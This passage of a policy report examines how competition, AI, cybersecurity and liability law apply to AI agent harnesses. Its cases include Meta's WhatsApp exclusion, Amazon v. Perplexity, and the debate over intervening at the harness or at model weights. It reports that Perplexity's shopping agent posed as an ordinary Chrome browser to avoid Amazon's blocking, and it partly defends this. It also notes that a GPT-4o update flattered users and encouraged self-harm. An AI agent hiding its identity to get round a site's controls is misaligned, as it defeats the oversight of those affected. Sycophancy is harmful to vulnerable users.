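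### Why the Commission could act before finishing its case

EU law allows a temporary order of this kind if a company seems at first sight to have broken competition rules and if waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission has used the power only once before under the current law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

On the first condition, the Commission found that Meta had probably dominated the market for consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta was probably abusing that position by refusing other companies access to infrastructure that it had developed for them and previously let them use.

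That history matters because the Commission can more easily find an abuse when a dominant company withdraws access it has already given than when it refuses access for the first time. *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a first refusal is generally an abuse only if competitors can't do without the access.

The EU's highest court also loosened the test in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. Google had refused to admit an app for finding electric-car chargers. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the app could survive without the platform, provided the owner built the platform for other companies to use. The competition-law blogger escadas argued in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* that WhatsApp's business interface clearly fits this description.

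These rules protect companies that have built a business on somebody else's platform. But they may also make a careful messaging service reluctant to admit agents at all. If it admits them as an experiment and they cause trouble, removing them may be harder than keeping them out would have been.

On the second condition, the Commission argued that the market for AI assistants is at an early stage, when small companies can still challenge large ones. If Meta AI gained millions of users while its rivals were shut out, a judgment in 2029 might come too late to help those rivals.

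The Commission didn't use the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms, even though it covers WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that the Act's duty to open messaging services helps rival messaging companies but doesn't extend to AI assistants' use of a business interface.

The order may not last. In 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sells pharmaceutical data. The court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them. The Commission must also meet a higher standard of proof in its main case against Meta. Steptoe expects that case to depend on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistant providers or merely attractive to them.

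Meta's claim that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary is reasonable, since ChatGPT has a popular app and Luzia is available on Telegram, on the web and as an app. A new, little-known company probably needs WhatsApp more than they do. The Commission has already rejected Meta's claim, but only for the purposes of the temporary order.

### Did the assistants strain WhatsApp's systems?

Meta's main public defence was technical. After the Italian order, a spokesperson complained that chatbots had put a load on Meta's systems that the systems weren't built to carry, GDN Online reported.

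This is plausible, if incomplete. A customer might send an airline three messages about a delayed flight, but could easily send an assistant fifty in an evening. Nearly all of an assistant's messages are replies to people who wrote first, and WhatsApp didn't charge businesses for such replies. Meta therefore carried a lot of extra traffic that brought in little money.

The Commission's full decision rejects the argument that technical pressure justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera said in June that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for changing its policy. She also said that the order required no burdensome engineering, because Meta only had to resume what it had been doing until January.

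Other facts also weaken Meta's argument about overload. The ban depended on a service's main purpose, not its message volume, so a new assistant with ten users had to leave while an airline's customer-service bot with a million users could stay. A cap on messages per account would have dealt with overload directly, and OpenAI had offered to share the costs. Meta readmitted the assistants in March for a fee, so its systems could presumably handle them by then.

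Meta's complaint about money is stronger than its complaint about strain on its systems. It may have to carry OpenAI's traffic for free until 2029, and a modest fee based on Meta's costs would seem fairer. Anthropic, which cited capacity when it dropped outside harnesses from its subscriptions, can charge for that extra use.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

The best-known dispute in the United States is about a website, Amazon. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

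Amazon didn't want Perplexity's shopping agent, the Assistant, on its site. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

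Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity's Comet browser of breaking its terms, making shopping worse and creating privacy risks. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Comet Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

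On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the anti-hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under that law because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had asked the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

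Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for agents. The case went back to the district court in August, and Amazon said it remained confident of winning.

The ruling doesn't force Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, or argue that their users have broken its terms. But at least for now, it can no longer threaten to treat the agent's maker as a hacker. OpenClaw might have an even better defence than Perplexity, because its users run it on their own machines.

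Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent is a problem for safety as well as for Amazon. If Amazon can't distinguish an agent from a person using Chrome, it can't ask the agent to confirm a large order with its owner. But Perplexity had a good reason not to identify the Assistant, because Amazon had made clear that it would block it. More agents would probably identify themselves if the law prevented large sites from blocking them merely for being agents. A site could then set reasonable conditions for the agents it recognised.

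### Android and iOS

An operating system controls more than a messaging app does. It determines which assistant responds when someone speaks to their phone, what that assistant can read from the screen, and whether it can press buttons in other apps.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission decided under the Digital Markets Act that Google must give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features as its own services have. According to BTW Media, these features include voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps, and models that run on the phone. Google must include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. The decision sets out what the law requires of Google and carries no fine.

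An assistant with these powers could read a security code from a text message and type it into a banking app, so Google has a serious security reason to be selective. It also has a commercial reason, because its own assistant, Gemini, competes with the others.

The decision lets Google be somewhat selective. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal blog post, explains that five of the twelve features it counts (the Commission counts eleven) are now "restricted", meaning an assistant must pass Google's certification scheme before using them. The Commission's April draft had ruled out this kind of discretion, and the post criticises its return. The Commission seems to have accepted that some access is too dangerous to give to everyone, but it put Google in charge of certifying assistants that compete with its own.

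Apple has the same general duty to open iOS, the iPhone's operating system. In March 2025 the Commission specified what Apple must do for connected devices such as headphones and watches, and how it must handle requests from developers. It doesn't seem to have issued an equivalent decision about AI assistants on iPhones.

### When can a gatekeeper refuse an agent for safety reasons?

European law allows some exclusions for safety. The Digital Markets Act permits measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect an operating system's integrity, as long as the gatekeeper justifies them. In the Android Auto case, the court accepted that a company may refuse an app that would endanger the platform's security. However, it is difficult to tell a real safety rule from an excuse.

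To stop assistants from sending scams to strangers, WhatsApp could forbid any assistant to message people who haven't written to it first or agreed to hear from it. WhatsApp could enforce much of this without reading messages, because it can see which account started a conversation. The table compares this rule with Meta's ban, using four requirements that a fair safety condition should probably meet.

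| Requirement | Meta's October 2025 ban | A rule against messaging strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes, but Meta alone decided whom it covered | Yes, in terms that developers can check before they launch |
| Equal for Meta AI | No, Meta AI stayed | Yes, if the rule covers every assistant on WhatsApp |
| Proportionate | No, it removed general-purpose assistants however they behaved | Yes, if Meta suspends only assistants that break it |
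| Open to appeal | Requests to Meta led nowhere | Yes, if an outside reviewer can reverse a suspension |

Safety rules that treat Meta AI and its rivals equally are hard to write. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp and does not need the business interface, so a rule written for users of that interface would not apply to it. The rule would have to cover anything that acts as an assistant, however it connects. Meta could also write a rule that Meta AI easily meets, such as a requirement to store all data on Meta's servers. A regulator should therefore ask what harm each rule prevents and whether a rival could prevent it by other means.

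Suspensions and appeals both have to be quick. A fraudulent assistant could rob many people if it stayed online while it appealed, but a small assistant could lose most of its users during a three-month suspension. Meta could suspend an assistant immediately when it had evidence of serious harm, then give the evidence to an outside reviewer who must decide within, say, five working days. This would cost Meta some money, but far less than a fine of 10% of turnover.

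The June order leaves limited room for such a rule. It requires Meta to restore the terms from before 15 October, which placed no special limits on general-purpose assistants. Meta can presumably still enforce the ordinary rules in those terms, for example by suspending an assistant that sends spam, as it would any other business. But a new rule aimed at assistants would change the restored terms, so Meta would risk a fine by introducing even a sensible one without the Commission's agreement.

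That is understandable, because Meta had already replaced its ban with a fee that the Commission considered just as bad. If the order had allowed any "reasonable safety condition", Meta might have used the exception to keep its rivals out for another year. Still, three years is a long time to freeze the rules for a technology that changes every few months. The Commission could reduce this problem by saying in advance that it would approve new safety rules that met the four requirements, and promising to answer each proposal within a few weeks.

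None of this would have much effect on OpenClaw. The order covers only the business interface, so it wouldn't stop WhatsApp from banning the phone numbers of people who link an agent to their own accounts. A new safety rule for the business interface wouldn't apply to those agents either, and a developer who found the rule too strict could tell users to link their own accounts instead.

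## What does the law require of those who make and run harnesses?

None of the main AI laws regulates harnesses as a separate category. The American laws on advanced AI apply to companies that train very large models, and the EU's AI Act applies to those who supply or use an AI system. The duties most relevant to a harness's default settings come from an EU law on software security, which imposes far lighter duties on OpenClaw's foundation than on a company selling the same code.

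| Regime | Model developer | Harness maker | Skill marketplace | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | If it supplies an AI system | Rarely | Mainly for high-risk uses |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only the largest | Only if it also trains very large models | No | No |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | Six companies | Only those six | No | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | If its model is part of a product | Yes, if it acts commercially | Rarely | No |
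| EU Product Liability Directive | If its model makes a product defective | Yes, if it acts commercially | Rarely | No |

### How the AI Act classifies an agent

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and doesn't define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the two can have different duties.

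The model's developer must document the model. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses such a risk, so the developer's duties can depend partly on what a harness lets the model do.

For systems, the Act distinguishes providers from deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A provider develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for a fee or for free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The business owner is a deployer when she uses her agent to pay the firm's bills, but not when she uses it to book her holiday.

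Anthropic is clearly the provider of Claude Code. OpenClaw is harder to classify because it comes without a model. The Act exempts most open-source systems, but its bans, high-risk rules and Article 50 transparency rules still apply to them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that Article 50 doesn't cover free, open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves.

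If OpenClaw is only a component, its foundation has no duties under Article 50, and whoever connects a model to it may be creating the system. Treating OpenClaw as a system seems more natural, because it has a chat interface and an agent loop, and few people who install it would think they had built one. But the guidelines aren't binding, so a court may have to decide.

### Agents have to identify themselves

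Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The Commission's guidelines apply this to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it should build the disclosure into the agent's architecture.

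In practice, the harness handles much of this work. When the owner's agent writes to a supplier about an invoice, the harness can add a line naming her business to every outgoing message, whichever model wrote the text. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as authorisation. Article 50 doesn't require an authorisation step, though, so an agent that pays every bill without asking could still comply.

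Article 50 wouldn't settle a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity either, because it protects people, not shopping websites. Breaking it can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains. Companies outside Europe aren't exempt, and the Agentic AI Foundation's guidance, *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, tells them to check where people will use the agent's output.

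### The same agent can become high-risk

Whether the AI Act's heavier duties apply depends on what the agent is for. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but normally not one that processes invoices. If the business owner asked her bill-paying agent to rank applicants, the same harness and model would become high-risk.

She might also become the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer who changes a system's intended purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties, including managing risks, building in logs and allowing for human oversight. The original provider normally has to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of free, open-source tools also don't have to sign an agreement on what help they will give. A sentence in OpenClaw's documentation could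 therefore leave her with nearly all the work, although she is probably the person least able to do it.

If she bought a recruitment agent from a company instead, she would have a deployer's duties. She would have to follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the agent, suspend it if it seemed dangerous, and keep any logs she controls for at least six months. These duties are much easier to meet with a harness that has good logs and a reliable stop button.

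These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

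Technical standards may eventually cover harnesses in more detail. A company that follows an approved EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Nannini and colleagues argue that the cybersecurity standard will have to address how to limit an agent's privileges, and they favour doing this outside the model. That could give permission gates a legal role without the Act mentioning them. However, they cite a report in which the Future Society, a policy group, predicted that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

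Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it affects.

### American laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), the law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

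New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

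The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Some of these companies also make harnesses, so an auditor might test the permission gates in Claude Code or Codex. But the state laws cover a company because of the models it trains, regardless of how many people use its harness. OpenClaw's foundation trains no models, so none of the three laws covers it. They would cover Cursor only if one of the new models it is training were large enough.

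California's law also concerns very large harms, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A bad default setting that let agents delete the databases of a thousand small firms, one at a time, would probably not meet that definition.

Colorado puts duties closer to the deployer. From January 2027, its law will require disclosure when AI plays a part in important decisions about people. An earlier version also required impact assessments and protection against discrimination, but a court blocked it in April, and the state then replaced it with a law that kept only the disclosure requirement.

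### China, Singapore and NIST

In China, companies that offer AI services to the public must pass a security assessment before release, label AI-generated content and take responsibility for the service. Darapaneni and colleagues report that China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists agents among the risks but hasn't yet led to a binding rule on agents.

Chinese authorities have mostly addressed OpenClaw's users. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the industry ministry had warned that badly configured installations could expose people to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Such notices are a quick way for a government to influence an open-source harness, because they don't require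 the foundation's cooperation. But they protect only organisations that the state controls, and those organisations lose the harness's benefits by keeping it out.

Singapore has gone further in describing good practice, though its guidance is voluntary. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, and to decide which actions need human approval.

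In the United States, the standards institute NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and has also worked on how agents should prove their identity and authority. NIST's standards are voluntary, but buyers can require them in contracts, which may be how the standards first apply to most harness makers.

### Scoring the laws layer by layer

Darapaneni and colleagues tried to measure how far six regimes reach into an AI system by scoring each regime from 0 to 3 at eight layers. A 0 means no provision reaches the layer, a 1 means only indirect rules or voluntary guidance do, a 2 means a general duty applies, and a 3 means a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at that layer.

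| Layer | EU AI Act | India | China | US federal and state | NIST | ISO 42001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
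| Feedback | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

(ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. India's column covers its data protection law.)

The agent layer concerns authority, such as what an agent may do for someone and what it may delegate to another agent. It scores lowest, and the only two regimes that score above zero on it are voluntary. The four layers a harness handles (retrieval, memory, authority and action) average about 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model.

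The preprint illustrates the gap with a hypothetical medical system that reads scans in an Indian health centre and can order a follow-up test without asking anyone. The system satisfies every rule that applies to it, but none of those rules determines whether it should have the authority to order tests.

Darapaneni and colleagues say that the scores are their own reading, not a measurement, and invite readers to change them. Two look too low. NIST gets a 1 for mentioning agents, but China gets a 0 although its voluntary framework also mentions them. The EU also gets a 0, even though the Commission asks in its guidelines that agents disclose whom they act for, which at least partly addresses delegation. Raising both scores to 1 would lift the agent layer's average from 0.33 to 0.67, but it would still be the lowest of the eight.

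Averaging also gives the same weight to the step from no rule to voluntary guidance as to the step from a general duty to a specific one. More importantly for harnesses, the EU column covers only the AI Act, not the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include ordinary software as well as devices. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers have had reporting duties since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

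A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, it must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and ship products with secure default settings. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) puts the maximum fine for manufacturers at €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

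The rule on default settings could matter a great deal for harnesses, because a regulator might well decide that a harness that runs commands without a sandbox or an approval prompt isn't secure by default. The Act doesn't specify either control, so the decision will depend on technical standards and how strictly authorities read them.

Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that under the Commission's July guidance, the Act generally doesn't cover freely available open-source software unless someone markets it commercially. A company can act commercially without charging for the software, for example by using it to sell another service. DeepSeek gives its harness away but sells use of its models, so it would probably count as a manufacturer.

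The Act also created the role of open-source software steward. According to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. OpenClaw's foundation seems to fit this definition well, since it is funded by donations and companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft build products on its code.

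GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) lists a steward's three duties. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy, tell the authorities about flaws it knows attackers are exploiting, and encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities. Stewards don't face administrative fines (heise online, *Cyber Resilience Act*), but an authority can order them to correct a failure (OpenSSF, *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*).

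An authority could therefore make OpenClaw's foundation write a missing security policy, but it probably couldn't make the foundation turn the sandbox on by default. A company that sold OpenClaw as an installed product, however, could be breaking the law by shipping the same defaults.

A company that sells a hosted version may also escape this law if customers reach the agent only through a web browser, because the Act generally treats that as a service, not a product. If customers install the company's app, the app is a product, and the servers it needs to work usually count as part of it. Two companies could therefore run identical agents and have very different duties because only one offers a desktop app.

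The Act hardly applies to skills. It defines software as computer code, and only about a tenth of the skills on ClawHub came with any code in May. A plain-language instruction to email someone's invoices to a stranger may not legally count as software. Hosting other people's software in an open repository doesn't by itself make ClawHub a seller either. ClawHub probably has some duties as a host under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, such as letting people report illegal content. But it can wait for reports of bad skills, because it has no duty to check skills in advance.

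### Who pays when an agent causes damage?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products sold after that date. It treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including through a browser, so a hosted harness that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act can still create liability under the directive.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule. An insecure default that violated the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore make a later damages claim much easier. The company can't avoid liability by disclaiming it in its terms.

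But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or for data used for work. If the business owner's agent pays a forged invoice, she has no claim under the Directive and would have to rely on her contract or on national law. A private user might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photos, but not if they could restore the photos from a backup for free.

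The Directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

| | Foundation that gives its harness away | Company that sells a hosted version | Unpaid volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 50, if the harness counts as an AI system | Provider, with Article 50 duties | No duties for contributing code |
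| Cyber Resilience Act | Steward's duties, no fines | Manufacturer if customers install its app, otherwise usually outside | Outside |
| Product Liability Directive | Exempt while non-commercial | Liable for defects, including those in open-source parts | Exempt |

A volunteer could lose these exemptions by selling a version of the harness under their own name.

It's fair to put most of the liability on whoever earns money from the software. Volunteers who fix bugs shouldn't risk a lawsuit, and few would contribute if they did. But this leaves someone who installs the free version of OpenClaw with nobody to claim against under the Directive. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's founder and earns money when people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in it, but it probably wouldn't be liable for OpenClaw's defaults because it doesn't supply the harness itself.

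### What the UN University report proposes

In the United Nations University report, Liu recommends that governments approve the model, the harness's configuration and the finished application separately, instead of combining the approvals as they now tend to do. Then a hospital that had approved a model for summarising notes couldn't give the same model access to patients' records without another review.

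The amount of checking would depend on the risk. An agent that only reads internal documents would need little, while one that can change a database or send messages would need much more. Liu would also consider how sensitive the data is, whether the agent affects anyone's rights, and whether people can undo its actions. These criteria seem a better guide to a harness's dangers than the AI Act's list of uses, since an agent with full access to a company's bank account can do a lot of damage without counting as high-risk under the Act.

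Liu illustrates this with an agent that receives requests for humanitarian aid. It can read approved sources and write to a structured case file, but it has no general internet access. Two people must approve any action that changes someone's eligibility for aid. If the agent runs out of steps before resolving a case, it must pass the case to a human.

Liu recommends that public bodies buying agents look beyond benchmark scores and ask whether they can read the agent's records, recover from its mistakes and replace its supplier. A slightly more capable agent may be a worse purchase if it does badly on these points. Liu also wants buyers to treat skills and plug-ins as parts of a software supply chain, with known origins, version numbers, integrity checks and, where possible, signatures. High-trust deployments would install them only from curated registries.

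No government seems to have adopted the whole package, but parts of it have counterparts in law or official guidance.

| Proposal | Closest government measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval for the harness | Singapore's voluntary advice on limiting an agent's tools | A legal duty |
| Assurance that rises with risk | The AI Act's high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Levels based on the agent's access and permissions |
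| Procurement conditions | China's notices to state bodies about OpenClaw | Conditions that a harness could meet to gain approval |
| Skills as supply-chain components | The Cyber Resilience Act's duty on manufacturers to check the components they use, from December 2027 | Skills that users install themselves |

Procurement rules are probably the easiest to adopt, because a ministry can change its own purchasing terms without new legislation. A large enough buyer could also affect the harnesses used outside government. If a health service refused to buy any harness with an insecure default, a company might find it cheaper to change the default for everyone than to maintain two versions.

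### Would these duties favour large companies?

Compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. If a yearly security assessment cost €100,000, a harness maker with €2 million in annual revenue would spend 5% of it on the assessment, while one with €2 billion would spend 0.005%. Anthropic and OpenAI already have lawyers and security teams, but a three-person start-up might have to stop work on its product to do the paperwork.

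Privacy law provides some evidence for this. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, but both effects had faded by the end of 2018.

EU lawmakers have tried to limit the burden on smaller firms. The Digital Omnibus simplifies the AI Act's paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The AI Act also caps a small firm's fine at the lower of the two maximums, so a company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000 for breaking Article 50. The Cyber Resilience Act excuses small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but in theory the same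 company could be fined up to €15 million for other failures.

The American frontier laws don't have this problem, because they cover only the largest developers. But a revenue threshold works less well for harnesses. A foundation with ten employees and no sales can set the defaults for an enormous number of agents, so exempting every small organisation would exempt OpenClaw.

Harness rules could instead depend on what the software can do and how many people use it. A hobbyist's harness with a few hundred users might need only an honest warning about its risks. A widely used harness that can spend money or delete files might have to ship with a sandbox and approval prompts turned on, whoever makes it. This needn't burden open-source projects much. OpenClaw, for example, already has both controls.

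Liu's proposal for open reference harnesses could lower the cost further. If a public body published a tested configuration and regulators accepted it as proof of compliance, a small maker could copy it instead of paying for its own assessment. This would reduce the advantage of large companies, though someone would have to update the configuration as attackers found ways around it.

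## Is the harness a better place to intervene than model weights?

The harness is usually a better place than the model's weights to intervene against accidents with popular agents. Controls there do much less against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can run an agent in a harness without them. Controls on weights can hinder that criminal, but mostly before a developer publishes the weights of a model capable enough for the crime.

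A developer can intervene at the weights by deciding who gets a copy or by changing what the model learns, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### The case for the harness

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known argument against relying on the model, which is that whether an output is safe usually depends on information the model doesn't have. One of its examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the linked page is malicious, and the criminal doesn't have to show it to the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

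A harness often has the missing information. If one agent builds the web page, writes the email and sends it to 5,000 strangers, its harness handles all three steps. But a criminal can split the steps between agents. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, rather than in the harness. Their essay is a better argument against relying on weights than for relying on harnesses.

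They also allow exceptions. They think it's important to train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. That seems right, and the two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest.

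*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to drivers. Training makes each driver safer, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and emergency lanes. Agents similarly need shared systems that link them to a responsible person, let somebody step in before a harmful action, and help people report or undo damage.

Much of this would sit outside the harness, because Chan and colleagues count the software around the model as part of the agent. However, their "oversight layer" does much the same job as a permission gate. They point out that it helps immediately, even if few people adopt it, whereas an ID for agents is useful only if others recognise it. Harness controls share this advantage, since the first person to switch on a sandbox benefits without waiting for anyone else.

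Credo AI's white paper *Agent Governance Configuration* (Sherman, 2026) makes the strongest claim for the harness. It compares the harness with two narrower checkpoints. A gateway between the harness and the model can inspect prompts and replies, but it can't always trace where information came from. A gateway between the harness and outside tools misses an agent's edits to files on a laptop. The harness handles both model and tool traffic.

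This comparison is fair, even though some tools act outside the harness. But Credo AI benefits if customers agree, because its new product writes safety settings for harnesses. The paper also concedes that most agents on the market, especially those built into other applications, let customers set few or none of the controls it recommends.

### The case for weights

Controlling weights means dealing with fewer companies than controlling harnesses, since a single programmer can write a basic harness. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a supplier's service. Far more companies make open-weight models, but only the most successful of these models get much use.

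Releasing weights is also irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI brought back the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

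The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but can't make people install it. Users can switch off any safeguard outside the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept both points in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models and would presumably prefer that neither were true.

Some harmful uses don't need tools. If someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon, the danger is in the answer, and a permission gate has no action to block. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A rule about agents' permissions wouldn't have prevented that use.

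Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about pathogens is already online, and that the difficult parts are getting materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. They accept that AI could help with these steps too, and their reply becomes weaker the more it does.

### How long does withholding weights help?

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the model can do something that freely available ones can't. Several groups have therefore measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's own estimates. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks.

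| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

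The private benchmarks may be the best guide to general ability, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Even so, every estimate of the gap is under a year. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap has probably narrowed.

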